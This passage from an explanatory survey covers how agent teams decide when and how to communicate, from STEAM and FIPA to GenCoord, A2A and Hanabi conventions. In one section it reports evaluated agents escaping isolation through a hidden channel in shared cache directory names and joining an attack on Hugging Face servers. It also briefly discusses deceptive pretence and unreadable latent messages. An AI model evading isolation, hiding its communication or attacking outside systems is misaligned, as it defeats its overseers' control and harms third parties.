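Suppose Bill is 80% sure that the rug is beyond repair, and that the penalty for a false alarm is 10 points. The left side is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and the right side is 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, so he shouldn't declare the rug unusable. STEAM also lets agents send a milder warning that the plan may be in danger. This warning has no false-alarm penalty, but it helps less than a definite announcement when the threat is real.

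In practice, STEAM used only low, medium and high values for these quantities, and its designers supplied the costs. It estimated τ on the assumption that teammates in the same place see the same things, so the estimate is too low if one of them was looking elsewhere.

Tambe compared a team that followed the rule with one that announced everything and one that spoke only when the penalty for silence was high. In attack missions, the team that announced everything sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as the team that followed the rule, and its simulation could no longer run in real time with more than six helicopters. In tests with four helicopters, the team that spoke only when the penalty was high got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message that the others probably needed. The penalty for leaving out that message was only medium, so the team stayed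 silent.

The near-silent team did complete one transport mission with one or two messages, far fewer than the team that followed the rule. Tambe acknowledges that the rule could have been more selective there. But when he made the transport helicopters late for their rendezvous, the near-silent team failed and the team following the rule still succeeded. Pilots following the rule also began announcing waypoints when visibility was poor, and sent fewer messages when a private radio channel became common to the team.

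### A model with costly messages

These tests show that STEAM's rule beat two crude alternatives, not that it was the best possible rule. To find out, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, built a general model of a team that can pay to communicate. At each time step:

1. Each agent makes its own observation of the world, which may be incomplete or wrong.
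2. Each agent chooses a message, or none, on the basis of everything it has observed and received so far.
3. The agents receive all the messages and update their beliefs.
4. Each agent chooses an action.
5. The team receives one reward, and the world changes in response to the actions.

The reward has two parts:

```
R(s, a, σ) = R_A(s, a) + R_Σ(s, σ),   with R_Σ(s, σ) ≤ 0
```

In each state of the world, s, the agents' reward has one part for their actions, a, and another for their messages, σ. The message part is never positive, so a message can increase the total reward only by leading to better actions. A policy specifies what each agent will send and do after every possible history, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, T.

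The model covers agents that see different parts of the same world, which an earlier model by Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein couldn't fully represent. But it assumes that every message arrives immediately and intact and that no agent forgets anything, so it leaves out the generals' lost messengers and Kim's limited memory.

Pynadath and Tambe then asked how hard it is to determine whether any policy can earn at least a given reward. The answer depends on what the agents can observe and what messages cost:

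| Messages | Each agent sees the full state | Together they see the full state | Even together they see only part | They see nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| May have a cost | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

Every entry is "complete", meaning that it is among the hardest problems in its class. A computer can solve problems in P in time that grows as a power of their size. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution that quickly. PSPACE problems need a moderate amount of memory but may take very long to solve. For the hardest problems in NEXP, even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

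Private observations make planning hard because an agent's policy needs an action for every history of observations it may face. Suppose two agents each make one of two observations at every step and have two possible actions. Over three steps, each agent may face 14 different histories (2 + 4 + 8), so it has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible policies, and the team has about 268 million pairs of policies. Over five steps, one agent alone has more than four quintillion policies.

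Free messages simplify the problem because the agents can share everything they observe. They then all know the same history, so a single planner can choose for the whole team. Pynadath and Tambe prove that no communication policy does better than sharing everything. An agent that has every observation can work out what its partners would have said under any other policy, and take the same action it would have taken under that policy. Extra information therefore can't hurt a perfect reasoner, although it did hurt the language models in *TeamGym*.

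When messages carry a penalty, finding the best policy is as hard in the worst case as it is without messages, because the penalty may be too high for the agents to send any. If every agent can see the full state, or none can see anything, messages make no difference because the agents have nothing to tell each other. These results concern the difficulty of finding the best policy, not how well the team would do. For example, planning is easier when no agent can see anything, but the team does worse.

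### Now or never

Since the best policy is usually impractical to compute, designers look for rules for deciding whether to send a single message. Pynadath and Tambe derived an exact rule. When an agent first learns that a shared goal has been reached, it compares the expected reward of announcing it now with that of never announcing it. The calculation covers every past and future consistent with what the agent knows, so the time it takes still grows exponentially with the number of steps. STEAM approximates this comparison using three numbers.

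They compared the rules on a team of two helicopters. An escort has to destroy an enemy radar at an unknown position, and a transport has to fly low, at half speed, until it knows that the radar is gone. The escort can announce this, or count on the transport's noticing. Pynadath and Tambe varied the message cost from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and did the same for how easily the transport can notice the radar's destruction. The table shows how much reward each policy lost compared with the exact now-or-never rule:

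| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never announce | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always announce | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low penalty for miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium penalty | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always staying silent and always announcing were equally bad on average, but in opposite circumstances. STEAM mostly followed whichever was better. But for any given cost and visibility, it could only announce always or never, whereas the value of the message also depends on how far the transport still has to fly. The message saves eight time steps when eight units remain, but only one when one unit remains. STEAM also tended to send too many messages when their cost was high and visibility was poor. Tambe had noticed one such case in 1997 and treated it as an exception.

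In many of these settings, the now-or-never rule sometimes left the transport uninformed, so reaching mutual belief wasn't worth the communication it required. This weakens Tambe's earlier defence of STEAM, that the theory of joint intentions requires a commitment to reaching mutual belief but not a message. The defence works when teammates will learn the news some other way, but not when an agent stays silent because telling them would hurt the team more than their mistake would.

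The now-or-never rule can also go wrong because an agent can often wait before deciding. When the transport was likely to notice the radar's destruction, the best policy was for the escort to pause for one step, see whether the transport was still flying slowly, and speak only if it was. Waiting improved the expected reward by 0.011 on average across the settings, and by up to 0.120.

Waiting can matter more in other cases, such as when Bill can delay until he sees whether Kim has noticed the ruined rug. In the version where she finds out half the time, there is a 15% chance that she is still about to make the mistake. If he speaks only then, he loses an average of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 points, compared with 4 if he tells her immediately and an expected 3 if he never tells her. Waiting is therefore best if the delay itself loses him less than 2.4 points.

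Judging messages one at a time also undervalues facts that matter only in combination, such as the river level and the dam in the evacuation problem. If neither fact alone would change the decision, sending either one by itself has no value, so both agents would follow the rule correctly and stay silent.

### Reminding a partner

The same calculation applies to reminders, except that the speaker has to estimate what its partner has in mind instead of what its partner knows. Suppose a reminder uses 1 point and would save Kim a complete search of her memory at a radius of 7, which uses 5.75 points. The reminder is worth sending if the chance that she would otherwise make that search is above about 17% (1 ÷ 5.75), a chance that Walker's agents never estimated.

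Jordan and Walker (1996), in *Deciding to Remind During Collaborative Problem Solving*, used simulated agents to test several ways of deciding whether to remind a partner of something. Their results supported their two main hypotheses, that an agent presents salient knowledge only when doing so reduces the overall effort of solving the problem, and that an agent can use the state of its own attention as a model of its partner's.

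The second hypothesis gives an agent a simple way to estimate how easily its partner can recall something. Bill can't look into Kim's memory, but they have heard the same conversation, so if he has to search a long way back for their agreement on the purple couch, she probably does too. This shortcut should work less well when one partner has a much better memory, or when the two have been working apart.

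### Posting to a board without being told to

Designers of language-model teams usually tell their agents to communicate, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI did so without being told. They were supposed to be isolated from one another during evaluations, but discovered that they could all read the directory names in a shared software cache, and used those names to post messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on servers run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

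The incident prompted Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, to study when agents communicate by choice. In each run, five copies of one model worked in private workspaces. Each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could test only a limited number of inputs per function. Each agent was scored only on its own predictions. A perfect score was 1, and always guessing zero earned about 0.5. The instructions mentioned a shared message board, but not other agents or any reason to post. Posting data could help an agent only by leading others to share theirs.

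Thirteen models took part in the main comparison, all at low reasoning effort. All five copies had the same functions, with eight queries for each. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Messages per run | Score without the board | Change with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.5 | 0.629 | +0.315 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27.7 | 0.652 | +0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.4 | 0.679 | +0.104 |
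| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | 0.582 | +0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.617 | +0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 0.583 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.504 | +0.010 |

Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing either. Models that scored higher when working alone tended to post more, but only Argon, Sol and Astra gained much. Five agents with eight queries each can pool 40 observations of a function, more than the 32 a single agent gets, so the models that posted nothing missed a lot of useful data.

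### Who writes and who reads

Eichhorn and colleagues then gave five of the models budgets of 4, 8, 16 or 32 queries per function and varied whether the agents had none, four or all eight of their functions in common. Research on people and other animals suggests that they learn from others more when learning alone is hard or risky and when the others face the same problem. The calculation for a single message leads to a similar conclusion, since a partner's data is most useful to an agent that has little of its own and needs the same answer.

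Luna posted no messages. The other four models posted more on average when their functions overlapped, though only Astra showed a clear effect across all budgets. Sol responded to overlap mainly at 8 and 16 queries. With 16 queries, Sol's agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before reading anything from a peer, whether or not they shared functions. After that, they posted another 31.8 messages if they shared all their functions and another 7.7 if they shared none. They apparently tried the board first and kept using it if the replies were relevant. In one run without shared functions, an agent told a peer that their values didn't match and never posted again.

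The query budgets had less uniform effects. Terra and Fable posted more when queries were scarce, while Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 queries. Sol and Astra gained little with only 4 queries, when they had the most to gain from pooling. In the conversations that Eichhorn and colleagues inspected, Sol and Astra often asked for general advice and rarely noticed that they had the same functions. With 32 queries, some agents decided that their own data was enough, and the gains largely disappeared.

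Agents often posted without reading. When all functions were shared and agents had 4 queries, 46% of Sol's agents read at least one message from a peer. This rose to 80% with 16 queries and was 46% again with 32. For Fable, the figure fell from 30% with 4 queries to 4% with 8 and zero above that. Most Fable agents checked the board, found it empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. Nobody was reading by then, so the summaries affected no predictions.

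The models' messages also differed in content. Eichhorn and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra divide the 1,243 messages from the main comparison into 3,326 units and label each by function. Assertions made up 92% of Fable's units and 94% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, and neither model asked for information or answered a request for it. Sol and Astra asked for data and committed themselves to actions more often than Argon did. Argon made more proposals and acceptances, and 18% of its units directed others to act, compared with 8–9% for Sol and Astra.

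Some exchanges closely resembled those between Bill and Kim. One agent offered to test two points "if everyone agrees", and another rejected the offer by telling the first not to. When an agent asked its peers to hold their queries, one replied that it was holding all eight for each function, which both accepted the request and made a commitment. The exact shares are less reliable than the examples because no person checked the labels.

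Timing may explain why Argon gained about three times as much as Sol or Astra. In one Astra run, the agents first shared results after spending seven of their eight queries. In an Argon run with the same functions, they held back queries until the first results came in, then divided up the remaining tests. A message about which inputs to test helps much more while the agents still have queries left. This explanation rests on only a few runs that the researchers read closely.

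Another experiment replaced the board with a shared folder containing a note from a fictitious agent that wanted to exchange data. Agents had instructions to explore their whole workspace, but these didn't mention the folder. Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run with 4 or 8 queries. Luna wrote none, although 149 of its 150 agents found the note. Some Fable agents judged the request irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

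### When listening has a cost

Posting and reading messages used up no queries in these experiments and carried no other penalty. Agents therefore had little reason to stay silent, and the results don't show whether they would stop sending messages if the penalty for sending one outweighed its benefit.

Eichhorn and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques that comes closer to testing this. Its agents had a fixed token budget for learning and doing their tasks, which they could spend on revising their own instructions or on inspecting and copying skill files written by other agents. Copying helped one model find useful skills sooner and made another search less on its own, but neither clearly did better than agents that learned alone on the same token budget.

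Developers can also train agents to cooperate. Another 2026 system, s³, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards agents for good results. This training improved how the agents combined information and explored. The system's prompts still introduce the teammates and guide their collaboration, so the agents don't have to discover that talking is worthwhile.

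## Fixed message formats and free conversation

An agent that sends a message must also show what the message is for. Walker's agents label each message with one of seven types. People usually write ordinary sentences, which can leave even a trained reader unsure whether a proposal has been accepted. Language-model agents can use either method. A fixed format makes the speech act easy to recognise, but it can express only what its designers thought of.

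### KQML and FIPA

Researchers began to standardise such codes in the early 1990s with KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. Its core, according to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), is an extensible set of "performatives", or labels for speech acts, such as ask and tell. If Bill told Kim what his rug is worth, the message would look roughly like this:

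```
(tell :sender bill :receiver kim :content "the green rug is worth 56")
```

Any program that knows the format can recognize this as a statement, even if it can't interpret the content. But KQML didn't define its labels precisely. Smith and Cohen warned in 1996 that designers couldn't be sure they all gave a label the same meaning, and incompatible dialects did develop.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) tried to prevent this by defining each label formally, in terms of the agents' beliefs, desires and intentions. To inform a partner of something, for example, an agent must believe it and intend the partner to believe it too. FIPA messages also have a field that names the vocabulary used in the content. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) objects that this field only named the vocabulary and gave agents with different vocabularies no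 way to reconcile them.

A more basic problem with definitions based on beliefs is that nobody can check from outside whether an agent follows them. When Bill tells Kim that the rug is worth 56 points, an observer can read the message but not the belief it is supposed to express. Bill's program may not store beliefs in any recognisable form. If a negotiation breaks down, the observer can't tell which agent broke the rules.

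Such rules can also forbid useful messages. FIPA based its definitions on Arcol, a language from France Télécom. In Arcol, an agent may tell its partner something only if it believes the partner doesn't already believe it. Under that rule Bill couldn't remind Kim of the rug's value, although such reminders helped Walker's agents when their reasons had to match. Other rules were too weak. Smith and colleagues point out that an agent making a FIPA request doesn't have to tell its partner if it stops wanting the action, so Kim could keep looking for a lamp that Bill no longer needs.

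A protocol can also settle what silence means. In KAoS, a system that Smith and colleagues analysed, an agent that doesn't answer an offer before a deadline is taken to have declined it, which spares agents from replying to many junk offers. Under this rule, unlike Walker's, a lost refusal can't be mistaken for an acceptance, but a lost acceptance can still leave the agent that sent it expecting help that isn't coming.

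### Commitments that anyone can check

The computer scientist Munindar Singh proposed defining messages by their public consequences instead. According to *G2CP* (2026), he argued that the meaning of a message should rest on social facts that everyone can observe. If Kim agrees to provide her lamp, she owes Bill the lamp, whatever she privately intends. A third program with a record of the messages can infer this commitment and look in the study to see whether she kept it.

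This handles two cases that are awkward for the theory of joint persistent goals. Kim may agree without meaning it, or she may mean it at first and then lose interest. In both cases she has made a commitment and broken it, which explains why Bill has grounds to complain.

*Combining mental attitudes and public facts in an ACL semantics* argues that the notion of public commitment has no clear definition and no connection with how agents reason. Kim's promise shows an observer what she has committed to do, but her program still needs something like beliefs and goals to decide whether to make the promise. The paper therefore keeps a logic of beliefs and intentions and adds a logic of what the agents have publicly established.

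Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, also reject using a single list of speech acts for every purpose. They argue that broad standard meanings rarely fit a particular application, so developers add their own meanings and leave them undocumented. Chopra and Singh recommend defining messages separately for each application, in terms of the commitments they create.

### How GenCoord forms a commitment

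GenCoord, the protocol that Zhu and colleagues built for their two Minecraft agents, fits this advice. Each proposal covers both the sender's work and the work it wants its partner to do next. For the crafting-table order, agent A might send the following in Short DSL, the protocol's compact code:

```
SELF resource.obtain(item=oak_planks,q=4)
     > resource.deliver(item=oak_planks,q=4,to=agent_b)
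REQ agent_b craft.item(item=crafting_table,q=1,input=oak_planks)
     > resource.deliver(item=crafting_table,q=1,dst=order_chest)
```

A offers to get four oak planks and hand them to B. It asks B to make a table from them and put it in the order chest.

When the sender has the private information about who should do what, the process works like this:

1. The sender's model writes a proposal. An ordinary program checks that it names the right agents, known skills and valid quantities.
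2. The partner receives the request, and its own model writes out the work it will do. Alternatively, a program copies the work from the request without using a second model.
3. Another program compares the two plans. The partner's work must match the request, the plans must agree on the item, quantity and place of the handover, and no step may depend on a later one.
4. If the plans are compatible, they become a commitment, and the sender owes the delivery.
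5. The game's inventories show whether the partner has received the goods. Once it has, it owes the rest of the work.

Zhu and colleagues write commitments in the form C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome). In the example, the two agents owe each other:

```
C(A, B, no condition,        B has received the planks)
C(B, A, B has the planks,    the table is in the order chest)
```

Under this condition, B owes nothing if the planks never arrive. The protocol also records the handover as an event. B has used up the planks by the end of the task, so checking its inventory then would wrongly suggest that A hadn't delivered them.

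When the partner, B, has the private information, it needs a way to refuse A's proposal. A proposes a division of work, and B answers with accept, reject or counter. A counter names one alternative from a fixed list, such as having A make the table and hand it over when it is finished. After an acceptance or a counter, A's model writes a final proposal that must be consistent with B's answer. A rejection ends the exchange without a commitment.

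In the first procedure, B has no private information that could count against A's plan, so a program that just copies the request does no worse. A fixed rule determines B's answer even in the second procedure, so the experiments test whether a model can revise its plan to fit an answer, but not whether it can judge a partner's proposal.

### Keeping the agreement and completing the task

GenCoord checks separately whether the agents did what they agreed to do and whether they completed the task:

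```
fulfilment   = partner received the goods ∧ agreed outcome reached
task success = no errors in carrying out the work
               ∧ required outcome reached
               ∧ the right agents did the work
```

The results differ when the agents have agreed on the wrong thing, as happened when the researchers replaced B's answer with an incorrect one. A single score would not distinguish agents that failed to do what they agreed from agents that carried out a bad plan.

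The distinction mattered in another test, where the agents had to work out the assignment from a description in ordinary language. Of the 2,198 failures after the agents had committed, 2,181 (99%) came after they had done exactly what they agreed to do. Only 17 arose while they were carrying out the work, so keeping their agreements more reliably would have prevented almost none of the failures. In the coding teams that Khatua and colleagues studied, by contrast, broken promises were a common cause of failure, so a designer needs to know which problem a team has before choosing a remedy.

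### Short messages save more time than structured ones

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to coordinate in three ways: with the compact code, in conversation, and in JSON, a common data format in which every field had a full descriptive name. The model succeeded at the same tasks each time, but at different speeds:

| Format | Tasks completed | Tokens written | Bytes sent | Median time to commitment | Median time for the whole task |
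|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact code | 128 of 128 | 79 | 76 | 2.27 s | 24.9 s |
| JSON | 128 of 128 | 268 | 303 | 7.07 s | 29.9 s |
| Conversation | 128 of 128 | 266 | 1,061 | 7.13 s | 30.1 s |

Compared with conversation, the compact code reduced traffic between the agents by 92.8% and the median time to commitment by 68.2%. It shortened the whole task by only 17.4%, because the agents spent most of their time moving and building in the game.

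The JSON messages contained the same fields as the compact code, but agreeing on a plan with them took almost as long as in conversation. A language model writes one token at a time, so a long message takes a long time to write even if it is structured. The compact code therefore saved time because it was short, not because it was structured. JSON reduced traffic by 71%, but this figure compares only the structured request with the whole dialogue in a conversation.

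The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a larger model that learned each method from four worked examples in its prompt. It succeeded in all 768 trials with the compact code and in 766 with conversation. Conversation used 2.8 times as many output tokens and 8.1 times as much traffic. The compact code shortened the average time to commitment by 30.4%, from 6.17 to 4.29 seconds. The smaller saving may be partly due to network and service delays, which the code can't reduce.

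Neither comparison tests whether agents can recognise an acceptance in an ordinary sentence. The small model's conversations included a step that converted the result into structured data, and the DeepSeek agents marked their proposals and acceptances with explicit codes. The results therefore measure the disadvantage of adding free text to a marked agreement, not how often agents would misunderstand each other if the agreement were unmarked.

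A shorter message can also leave more work for the partner. In one test, the sender gave only the goal and let the partner's program search for the steps. This cut the messages from 741 to 662 bytes but raised the partner's computing time from 0.065 to 2 milliseconds. Both amounts are tiny here, but Bill makes the same trade-off when he leaves Kim to search her memory for a reason.

Committing to several steps at once also raised success from 91.3% to 98.1% on four kinds of task that were absent from training, and it lowered the number of decisions per task from 2.91 to 1.98. A hand-written rule scored 100% on the same tasks, so they are a weak test of the value of flexible planning.

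The tests covered a narrow range of tasks. The main tests used eight templates with two possible assignments each. The compact code has eight skills, and neither agent's part of a plan can exceed five steps. Every message arrived, nothing in the world changed unexpectedly, and both agents had the same skills. In a harder test, the partner didn't know the structure of the task, so the sender had to spell out the work in full. Without further training, the small model produced a correct message only 43.1% of the time.

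### What Agent2Agent provides

Language-model agents have mostly replaced formats like FIPA's with natural language, according to *G2CP*, but developers still need a standard way to connect agents built by different companies. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) compares two current standards. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed, connects agents to each other.

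In A2A, one agent acts as the client and sends a message to a remote agent. As A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains, the remote agent can reply with a simple message, which completes the interaction, or open a task with a status that changes as the work proceeds. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields of a message and the possible statuses. A message has a field for which side sent it, but none for its speech act. The statuses cover some of the same ground:

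| What an agent wants to do | What A2A provides |
|---|---|
| Propose a task | An ordinary message with no label to mark it as a proposal |
| Accept | No "accepted" status; "submitted" means that the remote agent has acknowledged the task, and "working" that it has started |
| Reject | A "rejected" status, which ends the task |
| Ask for more information | An "input required" status, which pauses the task |
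| Make a counter-proposal | No status or label, although the agent can write one in its message |
| Withdraw a task | A cancellation request, which may not succeed |

The client therefore has to infer acceptance from the remote agent starting work. The remote agent can still reject the task later if it decides that it can't or won't continue, so this acceptance is not a firm commitment. The client can detect a rejection because the status changes.

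Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a rejected task can't receive any more messages. A remote agent that wants to make a counter-proposal should therefore ask for input and describe its alternative in that request instead of rejecting the task. If it has already rejected the task, the client can open a new one in the same conversation and refer back to the old one.

Developers can use A2A's extension mechanism to add labelled proposals and acceptances. The mechanism supports new kinds of data and new sets of task states, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026). The labels will work only between agents that support the same extension.

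A standard message format doesn't ensure that agents have agreed on the same thing. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* gives the example of a request to book a flight to New York. A2A delivers the request in a standard form but doesn't check that both agents mean the same thing by "New York". Existing security work has concentrated on confirming who an agent is. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that checks whether agents' negotiations over protocols like A2A make strategic sense.

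### Sending internal states instead of words

Two language models could also communicate without words. A model computes with long lists of numbers and converts the result into text one token at a time. Passing some of those numbers directly to another model avoids writing and reading a message. The receiver must be able to use the numbers, which is easiest if both agents run the same model.

People can't read such messages. Ni and Zou's technique for translating internal activity into words might recover some of the content, but it works better on some models than others. If Kim accepted the rug this way, an observer with a complete record of the exchange might not be able to tell, and so couldn't hold her to it. Agents could reduce this problem by exchanging evidence as numbers but stating their proposals and acceptances in text.

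### What free language adds

A code can express only the situations its designers anticipated. Suppose B finds the order chest full. GenCoord's list of counter-proposals covers who makes the table, so B has no way to suggest leaving the table beside the chest. B could explain the problem and propose a solution in one ordinary sentence if the format allowed it.

Agents can also give reasons in free language. In the furniture dialogues, one participant needed an explanation before agreeing to replace the red dining room. GenCoord's compact code has fields for items, quantities and places, but none for why an agent wants the work done, so a message in this code could list the new furniture but not the reason for buying it.

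Conversation also makes misunderstandings easier to repair. If a GenCoord message contains an invalid quantity or an unknown skill, the attempt fails. A partner that can ask "did you mean four planks or eight?" may save the attempt if the sender answers.

But free conversation is less predictable than fixed formats. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) explains that a formal label marks the purpose of a message, whereas developers using language models rely on instructions in the prompt to guide that purpose. Unrestricted text also gives an attacker more places to hide malicious instructions. The paper describes a proposed protocol that lets agents choose a message format to suit the situation. Two agents could then use a compact code for routine handovers and sentences when something unexpected happens.

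Agents can also combine a fixed format with free conversation in one message, by labelling the speech act and leaving the explanation free-form. Kim could mark her message as a counter-proposal to Bill's proposal number 14 and then explain in a sentence why her couch is better. The DeepSeek agents' conversations worked much like this.

Agents still need to read the text of a labelled message. If Kim marks her reply "accept" but adds "provided you also bring the chairs", she has made a counter-proposal. If Bill's program checked only the label, it would record a commitment that she hasn't made. It should treat any added condition as a new proposal, and rely on it only after both agents have accepted it.

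## Coordinating through observed actions instead of messages

An agent communicates by action when another agent sees what it does and changes its view of what the first knows or intends. Kim and Bill can't communicate this way, because they can tell each other about their furniture but can't watch each other move it. If two robots were furnishing a real house and one saw the other pick up a green chair, it could guess where the chair was going without receiving a message.

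### Being seen and meaning to be seen

*A Conceptual Framework for Self-Organising MAS* (Omicini, Ricci and colleagues) reserves the term "behavioural implicit communication" for an ordinary practical action that an agent performs partly so that an observer will understand it. A predator can observe where a fleeing animal is going, but the animal isn't communicating because it doesn't intend to tell the predator anything. When an agent collects rubbish along a road and knows that another agent with the same goal can see it, its work also conveys "I am cleaning here." The second agent then starts on the other side, and the two divide the job without negotiating.

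To coordinate through observed actions, one agent must be able to see and interpret what the other does, and the agent being watched must know what effect being seen will have. If Bill watches Kim through a window without her knowledge, he can avoid duplicating her work, but she can't count on him to do so. Omicini and colleagues call coordination "mutual" only when each agent watches the other, knows that the other is watching, and knows that the other intends to coordinate.

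Agents can also respond to traces that others have left in a shared environment. Heylighen's *Stigmergy* defines stigmergy as "coordination of actions through the traces of past activity." If Bill comes home after Kim has left and finds a green chair in the study, he can plan around it without having seen her put it there. Some traces are also messages. When a sergeant crossing a minefield tells his soldiers to walk in his footprints, each print shows them where to step. *Stigmergic Cues and their Uses in Coordination*, by Tummolini, Mirolli and Castelfranchi, simulates both kinds of trace. The simulated agents first adjusted to what others had happened to leave behind, and later acted partly to inform others about resources in a risky environment. An agent that doesn't know others are following its trace has no reason to warn them when the trace becomes misleading.

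### What Bill learns from a green chair

Suppose Bill thinks Kim is equally likely to be furnishing the study or the living room. He then sees her pick up the green chair. He believes that she does this 60% of the time when she is working on the study and 20% of the time when she is working on the living room. Bayes' rule gives his new belief:

```
P(study | chair) = P(chair | study) × P(study)
                   ÷ [P(chair | study) × P(study) + P(chair | living room) × P(living room)]
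                 = (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5)
                 = 0.75
```

How much Bill should change his estimate depends only on the ratio of 60% to 20%. An action three times as likely if she is furnishing the study turns even odds into 3 to 1. A second, independent action with the same ratio would raise the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. An action equally likely in both cases would leave the odds unchanged, however conspicuous it was.

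Those percentages come from Bill's model of Kim, which may be wrong. If she wants green furniture in the living room, and the true ratio is the reverse, Bill should have lowered his belief in the study to 25% after the first action and 10% after the second. Instead he has raised it to 90%, and watching her longer will only make him more confident.

Kim could also mislead Bill on purpose. Castelfranchi (2016), in *Pretence as deceptive behavioural communication*, explains pretence as exploiting the meaning that observers give to normal behaviour. Suppose that a quarter of the time when Kim is furnishing the living room, she hides this by picking up the chair as often as she would for the study. The chance of seeing her with the chair while she works on the living room rises from 20% to 30%, so when Bill sees her with it, his belief that she is furnishing the study should be two thirds instead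 of three quarters. If she always did this, he would learn nothing from seeing her with the chair. A teammate has no motive to deceive him, but she may pick up the chair just to get it out of her way, which weakens the evidence in the same way.

### Reading more into a hint

In the card game Hanabi, partners convey much of their information through which hints they choose to give. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. The 50 cards come in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team scores up to 25 points by building each colour in order. It loses one of its three lives whenever someone plays a card that doesn't fit. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team has only eight hints and recovers one each time somebody discards a card, so good players consider why their partner gave this hint at this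 moment, as well as which cards it identifies. Hints are still messages, so Hanabi isn't a pure case of communication by action.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures the effect of this extra information. For each card played, the paper calculates the chance that it would fail given only the literal hints and the visible cards. Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and isn't a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would be playable. If eight cards matching the hints are still out of sight and three of them are playable, the predicted chance of failure is five in eight. The "convention gap" is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual one. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what they have been told and seen,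 and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

Pairs of people had a gap of 26.2 percentage points. Only 5.3% of the cards they played failed, but 15.6% would have failed if they had always played the card that looked safest from the literal evidence. People playing with AI partners had a gap of 16.4 points, and its size depended heavily on the partner. The cards they played looked about equally risky with each of three AI agents, but 14.4% failed with an agent that chose its hints by reasoning about intent and 34.4% failed with one that didn't.

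In simulated games between rule-based programs, the gap was −0.6 points. Most of the programs' plays were certain to succeed on the literal evidence alone, which left little room for a gap. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. A positive gap also doesn't prove that two players share a convention, since a partner who just hints at playable cards will produce one too.

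### Why good partners fail with strangers

Programs that learn Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves come close to a perfect score, but they may do badly with anyone else. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested several in the two-player game. Their partners included bots trained on games between people, and Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows a written set of human conventions. These are the average scores:

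| Player | With itself | With a version from a separate run | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, with the conventions supplied | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by Fable's program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

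Self-play rewards any convention that both copies of an agent happen to follow. A red hint could mean "play your newest card" in one training run and "discard your oldest" in another. Each pair does well, but a player from the first run has a wrong model of a partner from the second, as Bill had of Kim. Off-Belief Learning avoids many of these arbitrary conventions. At the first level, an agent interprets earlier moves as if its partner had made them at random. At each higher level, it assumes a partner from the level below. Agents from separate runs then understand each other well, but they still can't follow Will-Hanabi's conventions.

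The programs in the third and fourth rows come from a language model that had two hours to write and test a strategy. The program then played without consulting the model. Giving Fable the conventions in words raised its score with Will-Hanabi from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. The conventions didn't consistently help the four language models' programs play with the bots trained on human games. For the last row, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network through self-play and penalised it for departing from the moves of Fable's program. The network learned to play more skilfully while keeping conventions that others could follow.

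Language models that choose each move themselves have also improved. The ones tested in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) averaged around 10 points. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, and the best, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, averaged 15 to 18, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. At first, the game software listed what each player could deduce about their cards. When the models had to keep track of this themselves, o3 lost about 1.2 points, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7. Part of the models' difficulty is therefore remembering what the team already knows, which is separate from working out what a partner meant.

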